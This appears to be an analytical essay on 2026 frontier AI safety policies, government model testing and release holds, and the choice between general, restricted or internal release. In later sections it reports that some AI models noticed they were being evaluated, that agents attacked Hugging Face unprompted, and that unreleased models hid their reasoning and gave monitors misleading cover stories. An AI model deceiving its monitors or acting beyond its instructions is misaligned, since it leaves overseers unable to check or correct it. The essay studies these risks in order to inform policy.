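Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the previous generation, had already reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to Google's model card as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

On September 30, Google announced that it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and restrict who could use it (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's framework lets it count a small, private deployment as less risky, so it can restrict a model for safety reasons whether or not the model has reached a critical level.

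Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. The report's main findings on automated research are that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating AI research from start to finish.

Google has two critical levels for automated research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google found that Argon had not reached this level. Nobody can know whether a model has accelerated research until people have used it for research, so an assessment before internal use can't determine whether the model has reached the level. Any warning at that stage has to come from the alert threshold.

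A model reaches the second level when it can fully automate the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team, in which case a model could qualify by replacing a small group with unusually routine work. It could also mean every team, which would make the level close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

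Four weeks after restricting Argon, Google announced another frontier model. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as the company's strongest, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. Such a short gap leaves little time to learn from one model before assessing the next.

### Does the margin survive a large jump?

Google's buffer works if no model improves by more than the buffer's width between full assessments. Suppose the critical level for hacking is attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and Google sets the alert at 10 hours. The length of attack a model can complete would have to double twice to cross the gap. AISI estimated in 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months for hacking tasks, and at that rate the crossing would take 16 months. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported for METR's new suite, which measures different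 work, it would take just over seven months.

Averages like these hide jumps between individual models. If one model stays just below the alert threshold with 9-hour attacks, its successor needs to be only about 4.4 times better to cross both thresholds at once. Something like this happened at Anthropic in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never turned Firefox crashes into working attacks, while Mythos Preview, announced about two months later, rarely failed. An alert set at a 20% success rate on that test, for example, would have given no warning.

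Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* disputes that the 2026 models were a sudden jump. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a corrected version of the SWE-bench software test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%, slightly above the projected trend.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a failure at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete about 3% of attacks (0.7 to the power of 10). At 95% per step, it will complete about 60%. Steady progress on the steps produces a large jump in completed attacks. A company that wants an early warning should therefore set alert thresholds for the steps as well as the whole attack, because progress on the steps is more gradual.

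A jump also doesn't mean that Google would release the model unknowingly, because it fully assesses any new frontier model before the first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as to a few trusted testers. But Google would have less time to prepare, and might have a finished model past the critical level without suitable safeguards while competitors were releasing their own models. It could also have been using the model internally for weeks. The framework allows Google to test more often or widen the buffer when progress speeds up, but Google has to notice the acceleration first, which it can't do with a saturated test.

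### One model under both policies

Suppose a model scores 95% on a hacking test, above the 80% its developer had decided beforehand would indicate danger. Experts then try to get the model to break into a realistic, well-defended network, and it fails.

OpenAI would have to decide whether the expert review was good enough to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. If the experts had two days and poor tools, the model's failure would be weak evidence that it was below the threshold, and OpenAI's precautionary rule would require the company to treat it as having crossed. If they had several weeks, good software and a version of the model without safeguards, and it kept failing at the same essential step, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it was below the threshold. If the doubt concerned High capability, the precautionary rule would require safeguards before release. If it concerned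 Critical capability, OpenAI would also have to restrict its own work on the model immediately, as it did with Astra.

At Google, the score would be above the alert threshold, which is set below the critical level. Google would then have to assess how close the model was to the critical level and prepare a response. The expert review would be part of that assessment. If Google concluded that the model had reached neither a critical nor a tracked level, it would consider the risk acceptable for release under its framework. If it concluded that the model had reached the critical level, it would need safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

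The two policies can therefore lead to different decisions on the same evidence. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 30% chance the model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI would apply the safeguards because the ability hasn't been ruled out. Google asks whether its assessment "indicates" that the model has reached the critical level. A team could fairly answer that it probably hasn't, though a more cautious team could read "indicates" differently. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

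OpenAI's rule is safer in this example, but it moves much of the judgment to a later stage, when someone has to decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. That may be no easier than deciding what the model can do. At both companies, the developer's own employees make these decisions.

Both policies also take competitors into account. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google may judge that a release adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This makes sense for a single company, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful company's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

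### Meta and xAI

Meta relied on safeguards when it released Muse Spark Contemplating in June. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cites the model's state-of-the-art refusal of dangerous chemistry and biology requests as a reason for releasing it in the Meta AI product. Apollo had found that an earlier Muse Spark recognised unusually often that it was being tested, which makes refusal rates weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a real attacker. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation under xAI's own framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, moved Meta up from sixth to fourth and dropped xAI from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI used a wider range of tests and worked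 with outside testers.

### OpenAI's autumn

Doubts persisted inside the industry despite that ranking. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

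The pauses in August support OpenAI's reply. However, most of them followed a security breach that the company had failed to notice for days, so they don't show that it would slow down without a breach. Robinson was well placed to see how the company reached its conclusions, and culture matters a great deal when a policy relies on phrases such as "sufficiently minimise". But outsiders will find it hard to check a charge as general as a broken culture.

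In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios about the companies' unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Without the text of those requirements, outsiders can't tell what would trigger a delay or who could waive one.

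OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal two days before Mills's article. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens, log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

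where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction. OpenAI measured it on code kept out of training, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models have gone below 0.8, the range where Pachocki says transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics began to appear, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. If these are natural logarithms, the usual convention, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

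Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he wrote, adding that developers may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor models better. He suggests a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning as one milestone.

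Perplexity is attractive because models can reach the top score on a benchmark, but none can predict new code perfectly, so there is always some error left to measure. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would miss those gains.

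Comparing companies is harder because, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total error of 800. The one that splits the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,150 scores about 0.70, just inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided that every company used the same text and kept it out of training.

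A limit on perplexity would also miss improvements that come after pretraining. Project Naptime, for example, made GPT-4 Turbo far better at hacking by changing only the software around it, which left the model's perplexity unchanged. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover such gains, and for hacking or biology that means relying again on the tests that models are already saturating. His proposal does add a limit that companies would agree on before anyone knew which model would reach it, and so before any of them had a finished product to defend.

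## What do governments ask of the laboratories, and does it conflict with their own testing?

Governments ask AI laboratories to let officials test their models, to help defend against what the models can do, and sometimes to withdraw a model or limit its release. The US government did all three in June 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit models for testing and to help find and fix software flaws. On June 12, his administration issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, and by June 25 it had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next one.

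A laboratory can struggle to satisfy all of these requests. Defenders need access to a model before they can use it to find flaws, so holding back its release takes away some of the help that the same government wants. A laboratory may also be less willing to submit a model for testing if an alarming result could prevent the launch.

### The order of June 2

Until then, the federal government had tested frontier models mainly through CAISI. In May, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also submitted models to CAISI, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 over concerns that the order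 could make American companies less competitive. By the time Trump signed it, the proposed review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies included the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking. Its director, after consulting other officials, decides how well a model must do on the benchmark to count as a "covered frontier model". No other danger counts towards that label, so a model that could do all the work of Anthropic's researchers but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

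The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development qualified as covered. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two would choose together. The developer could offer much less than 30 days, and the release to partners may come well before any public release. If the framework had existed in April, any government access to Mythos Preview under it would have come before Project Glasswing began.

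The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for cyber defence with the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm the ones they found, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Under a separate provision, CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A single model had already found thousands of serious flaws, so sorting and fixing them was probably a bigger bottleneck than finding more.

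The order's section on testing ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers who take part keep control over when they release a model. That is a fair reading of the order, but the disclaimer applies only to the testing section. Elsewhere, the order leaves intact any authority agencies already have by law. The administration used one such authority, export controls, ten days later.

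### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials went over it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said the administration did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that it was still unpublished, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

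Keeping the benchmark secret has an advantage, because developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in June that laboratories might try to "game" any benchmark that regulation relied on. But this is a reason to hide only the tasks and perhaps the threshold. It wouldn't help anyone cheat if the government published which companies take part, how long a review lasts and what happens to a model that qualifies as covered.

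Critics have focused on those missing details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports a warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that federal agencies faced a lawsuit by early September, amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption. This is only an allegation, but the administration can't easily rebut it while the text is secret. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for relying on verifiable evidence about AI rather than faith in institutions alone.

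Leaks about the administration's framework suggest some large gaps. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review applies only to closed models, which their developers tightly control. The administration may have begun with these because they are currently the strongest. But an error before release matters more for open models, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model after finding a problem, as Anthropic did in June. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* includes the criticism that the framework, judging by the leaks, doesn't seem to address many core concerns about AI safety.

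The public also lost a source of test results. While putting the June order into effect, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story covered in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the strongest models and how much the public should see. The NSA has since taken a key role in the programme. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but wouldn't name the companies taking part.

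The programme may also be less voluntary in practice than it is under the order. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the partners who get early access to their models. The approval reportedly runs through a programme called Gold Eagle, though the White House maintains that participation is voluntary. Under the order, a developer and the government choose partners together, so a government veto would go considerably further.

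### Opposition to wider Mythos access

The first dispute over holding a model back began before the order. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos Preview, which the NSA was already using, from about 50 organisations to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration objected because it feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing down the government's own use of the model.

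The fear of misuse had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced its limited release, a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model. Each additional partner adds another place from which access could leak. The concern about computing power has nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous. As a customer itself, the government was competing with other customers for that computing power while also advising on who those customers should be.

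Anthropic's relations with the US government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a national security supply chain risk after the two failed to agree on military use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not allow the model to be used in autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. At the same time, the White House was working on a way for agencies to use Anthropic's models despite the designation.

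The White House's objection delayed the expansion at most. By early June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, a larger number than the White House had opposed. Either the administration changed its mind or Anthropic went ahead anyway.

### The directive of June 12

The administration's next intervention, a directive issued on June 12, had legal force and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) attributes the directive to the White House, while Axios attributes it to the Commerce Department, which administers many export controls. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, and many of its corporate customers employ engineers from other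 countries.

The administration was worried about hacking. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that both models' cybersecurity abilities had raised fears in Washington and on Wall Street. A cyber law expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government suggested that Anthropic may have thought the government's test results were inaccurate. If so, the two sides disagreed about the model's abilities as well as how to handle it, and outsiders had no published test to settle the first question.

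Two days after the directive, more than 100 technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration that the ban had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They had a point about defenders, who had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers got a comparable model. But the claim of no real risk was too strong, because Anthropic itself had kept Mythos Preview from the public over its hacking ability and had released Fable 5 only with safeguards it knew were imperfect.

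Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, thought the government shouldn't necessarily restrict Mythos yet, because understanding a flaw is a long way from turning it into a weapon and carrying out an operation. He expected that restrictions might make sense for later models.

Critics also complained of unequal treatment. Shortly after the directive, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the CyberGym test, and the government did not visibly object. OpenAI also announced more partnerships in countries including France, Japan and South Korea. Axios could not establish why OpenAI was free to proceed, but noted reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the directive.

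A single benchmark score doesn't prove that two models are equally dangerous, and the government may have had other evidence. OpenAI also aimed its model at security professionals, whereas anyone could use Fable 5. That would justify treating Fable 5 differently, but not Mythos 5, because Anthropic restricted access to it too. Because the administration gave no explanation, companies couldn't tell which result, or which kind of customer, would trigger a ban.

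Mythos 5 returned first, on a limited basis. In a letter seen by Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so at least one foreign government body had access within weeks. Fable 5 took longer, but by September Anthropic was releasing its successor, Fable 5.1, to everyone. Lutnick's phrase doesn't show whether Anthropic had improved its safeguards, the government had corrected its tests, or the two sides had reached a deal.

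### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On June 25, news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from the White House's science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy.

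A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and it wanted to be sure of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI agreed with the administration that the model was "on par" with Mythos, according to Gold, and accepted the limit on its release. Sam Altman told employees that this wasn't OpenAI's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with a limited preview.

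The administration restricted an OpenAI model less than two weeks after restricting Anthropic's, which weakens the theory that it was simply favouring OpenAI. OpenAI had been showing the government GPT-5.6's capabilities since before the Anthropic directive and could plan a staged launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. Early testing by the government may have spared OpenAI a more disruptive hold later, though one pair of cases can't establish that.

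The June order didn't help in either case, because the agencies had until August to design the framework. OpenAI executives made the same point at the time, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, which described the result as an odd interim period when cooperation didn't seem very voluntary. The administration had just shut down a competitor's product, which made its requests hard to refuse.

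The holds also divided Trump's supporters. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued that restricting the best American models would hurt the United States in its race with China. Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, the holds did less to keep these capabilities from attackers than the administration hoped, though they could still have given defenders a little time. Several investors and executives told Axios they would accept rules but objected to case-by-case decisions.

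### UK AISI loses access and regains it

In September, the dispute spread to tests run by another government's institute, AISI, which has typically tested leading models before release by voluntary agreement with the companies. On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations but did not give it to AISI. On September 22, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the institute's second blow that month.

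The Office of the National Cyber Director had made this request too. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". The request was therefore about who tested first, not about whether AISI's testing was good or necessary. But when a company launches a model soon after the US review ends, AISI may miss the chance to test it before release.

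The administration reversed its position within weeks. The Telegraph broke the news on October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. He had lobbied for the change and credited a summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI will be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any such outcome is (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

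The reversal seems to have taken effect. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and measured how often the model suspected it was in an alignment evaluation. AISI would have had no reason to look for this in a review limited to hacking, and under the September policy it might have found it only after the launch.

### The cryptography warning

The laboratories have also reported their own discoveries to the government. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

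The weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies think the public is in no immediate danger, but they are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They have not published their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

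The warnings before December 5 were confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours in late November that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which independent cryptographers thought impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA urged an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

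Monday's attack was unrelated to the weaknesses behind Wednesday's warning, but readers could not have known that until Saturday. Cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and Bitcoin fell sharply. The companies and the government then issued coordinated statements. "The world is not ending," a US official told Caputo and colleagues.

Secrecy makes more sense here than for the testing framework. Publishing the mathematics would help attackers immediately, while banks and software companies need months or years to replace their encryption. A company acting alone would struggle to manage such a disclosure because it wouldn't know which classified systems relied on the weak cryptography and couldn't order federal agencies to replace it. But without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the government and the companies waited before warning them.

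The discovery came from ordinary pre-release testing, which the companies describe as a way to learn what a model can do and to give defenders time. So the same work can serve as a developer's own testing and as help with national defence. The discovery is also an unusually definite reason to hold something back. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards will have to last well beyond the companies' own switch in 2027, because much of the world will take longer to switch.

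The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories independently found weaknesses within months of each other, which supports her argument. This is a reason to look for weaknesses early and warn people about them, but it doesn't show that a company should sell a model that can find more of them.

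### The White House accord

On September 29, between the UK dispute and its resolution, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the companies committed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

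Outside evaluators can be a strong or weak control. A company could embed a team for months, as OpenAI later agreed to do with Apollo, or hire a friendly consultant for three days. A one-page text can hardly settle questions such as what evaluators may see and publish. A board has more power than an evaluator because it can stop a launch, but its members usually have duties to the company and its shareholders. The two could work well together if evaluators reported directly to the board.

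Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment and the administration's anger, but probably no legal penalty. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", which could be stricter. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

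The administration has since put some pressure on developers to honor the accord. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The June order created no duty to report incidents, and a moral commitment can't create a legal duty, so it is unclear what the force could do to a company that didn't report one. The force's chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, invoked the accord again in December when he responded to the cryptography statement.

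In the next two months, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged embedded evaluations that went further than the accord. The accord probably wasn't the main cause, since Amodei had committed Anthropic to the idea in September and the Hugging Face incident had put OpenAI under pressure long before. But it may have made it harder for either company to back out.

### Where the requests get in the way

Much of what follows is inference, because neither the companies nor the government has published a full account of how the reviews fit into a laboratory's testing schedule.

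Government testing does not have to delay a release if it runs alongside the developer's own testing. Suppose a company has a nearly finished model 40 days before its planned launch. If US officials, AISI and METR all start at once, each can have up to 40 days. If US officials take the first 30 days alone, everyone else gets ten, which is too short for a project like METR's three-week attacks on monitoring systems. The September policy therefore threatened the work of other outside testers more than the laboratories' own tests.

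The company could keep its launch date flexible, but if it faces competitors it will be reluctant to wait. It could also give officials an earlier snapshot of the model, though this may differ from the finished version. A longer review by one government can therefore easily leave less time for other reviewers.

Laboratories may be shorter of staff than of time. Someone has to explain the model to officials, set up secure access, help with elicitation and answer questions about the results. For a review of hacking, the staff best suited to this are the hacking specialists who would otherwise be building new tests. The clearinghouse also needs people with similar skills to confirm flaws and judge which are urgent. Computing power is limited too, as the White House pointed out in the spring, and a laboratory that must serve government users, trusted partners and testers at once may put the testers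 last.

The US government's focus on hacking could also distort what laboratories test for. A company that needs good relations with Washington has a strong reason to test cybersecurity thoroughly, because the results could determine whether it may launch a model. It has less reason to spend money on testing whether a model deceives its developers, which may not affect the review at all. The US focus is understandable, because hacking was the danger with the clearest evidence in 2026. But agents had attacked Hugging Face without any person telling them to, and a measure of hacking skill can't predict whether a model will use that skill without being told to.

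Secret results are of limited use even when the tests are good. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a laboratory might learn its model's score. But it could hardly publish a classified score in a system card, and independent researchers couldn't check how the NSA had elicited the model's abilities. If the benchmark saturated, as many public ones have, the public wouldn't know. CAISI's silence makes this worse, because its reports were an unclassified alternative.

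The most serious conflict is that a government's power to hold a model back can discourage thorough testing. The legal expert who spoke to Bloomberg Government asked why a company would cooperate with government tests it considered inaccurate if they might lead to a drastic ban. Even when tests are accurate, a laboratory that works hard on elicitation will find more dangerous abilities and bring more restrictions on itself, while one that tests half-heartedly can truthfully report that it found less. Fixed rules would reduce the temptation to test less thoroughly, because a company would know in advance which safeguards would let it launch a dangerous model.

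Laboratories have shown little sign so far of responding by hiding results. Anthropic took the cryptographic weaknesses to the government even though the administration had shut down its products a few months earlier, and OpenAI did the same after the limits on GPT-5.6. Both had good reasons, including the danger to their own systems.

### What governments can add

A government can also produce evidence that a laboratory couldn't get alone. The NSA knows a great deal about foreign attackers and about the defences of classified networks. It can test whether a model would help a particular hostile group break into a particular kind of system, while a laboratory has to guess what that group already knows and what it lacks. A model that helps an expert team only a little might help a less skilled one a lot, and intelligence agencies are better placed to know how skilled each group is.

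Government testers can also run the same tests on several companies' models. A laboratory rarely gets access to a competitor's unreleased model, and results from different system cards are hard to compare because each company chooses its own software, prompts and number of attempts. The administration judged GPT-5.6 to be "Mythos-like", a comparison that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have made properly before release. If officials had shared enough about the experience with Mythos, OpenAI could have used it to help decide which safeguards its own model needed.

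Testing by a second government makes mistakes easier to catch. AISI and CAISI use different staff and tests, so if both fail to draw out an ability, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than if only one had tried. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that each body would find 70% of the time. If their efforts were independent, both would miss it 9% of the time, compared with 30% for one alone. In practice, they would miss some of the same abilities for the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller. They also have to compare results, which is difficult even between close allies when scores are classified.

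Much of this benefit depends on officials telling the developer what they find. If they discover that a model can break into a certain kind of system, the laboratory needs enough detail to adjust its classifiers and check later models for the same ability. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models, and the public learned only that there was a security concern and, later, that there had been progress. A short unclassified summary after each review, giving the type of danger, the length of access and whether the developer disputed the result, would let other testers look for the same problem while revealing little to an attacker.

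## Who should decide on release when tests cannot?

As a test gets worse at catching dangerous models, a larger share of the models it clears are dangerous. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 candidate models are dangerous and that a test clears 95% of the safe ones, or 9,025 models. If it catches 90% of the 500 dangerous models, it clears the other 50, so about 0.6% of the 9,075 cleared models are dangerous. If it catches only half, it clears 250 dangerous models and the share rises to about 2.7%. If the test can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones at all, the share is 5%, the same as before testing.

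In general, if d is the share of candidates that are dangerous, c the share of those that the test catches, and s the share of safe models that it clears, then

P(dangerous, given cleared) = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)s]

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of models are dangerous or how many of those a given test would catch. But d is likely to rise as models improve. If it rose from 5% to 30%, a model that passed the better test would have a 4.3% chance of being dangerous, almost as high as the 5% chance for an untested model before the rise.

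The acceptable probability that a model is dangerous depends on how much harm releasing it would do if it is, compared with the harm of holding it back if it is safe. If the first harm is 100 times the second, the break-even probability is about 1%, and a developer could release a model after the better test but not after the weaker one. If it is 1,000 times the second, neither test would be good enough. This assumes that holding a model back removes the danger, but a delay only postpones it if nobody improves the tests or the safeguards in the meantime.

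### From general release to a pause in training

The argument for releasing a doubtful model to everyone, with safeguards and monitoring, is partly economic. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, as saying that developers recoup much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model earned its revenue evenly over a hypothetical six months, each week of delay would cost about 4% of that revenue. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball also thinks AI is more likely to turn out badly if only a small group can use the best models, because that group already has the most economic and political power.

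The main objection to general release is that safeguards sometimes fail, as Astra's refusals did on about one in 12 requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. A company can correct its mistakes when the harm is limited, but with a biological weapon it might learn of the mistake too late.

Restricted release gives defenders a head start and leaves the company with far fewer users to monitor. But someone has to choose those users, and any of them could leak access, as happened with Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Restricted release is also hard to sustain commercially. Ball points out that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve 100 government-approved companies. It therefore works better as a stage lasting a few months than as a permanent arrangement.

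A company can also keep a model for internal use only. Mills reported in November that people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been debating whether to do this with all future frontier models. Her sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were, and some feared they would choose profits over safety.

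If a company uses a model only internally, criminals can't misuse it unless they steal it, and the company can still do valuable work with it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some of Mills's sources imagined companies keeping the strongest models to themselves and letting outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business.

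Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's view, since OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Internal use also lets a company speed up its own AI research with a model the public may know nothing about, because companies usually publish system cards only at release.

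Mills had more than two dozen sources, but they were anonymous and the two companies employ thousands of people, so her report can't show how common these fears are. The claim about hidden reasoning is easier to believe because AISI has separately found that recent models are becoming harder to monitor.

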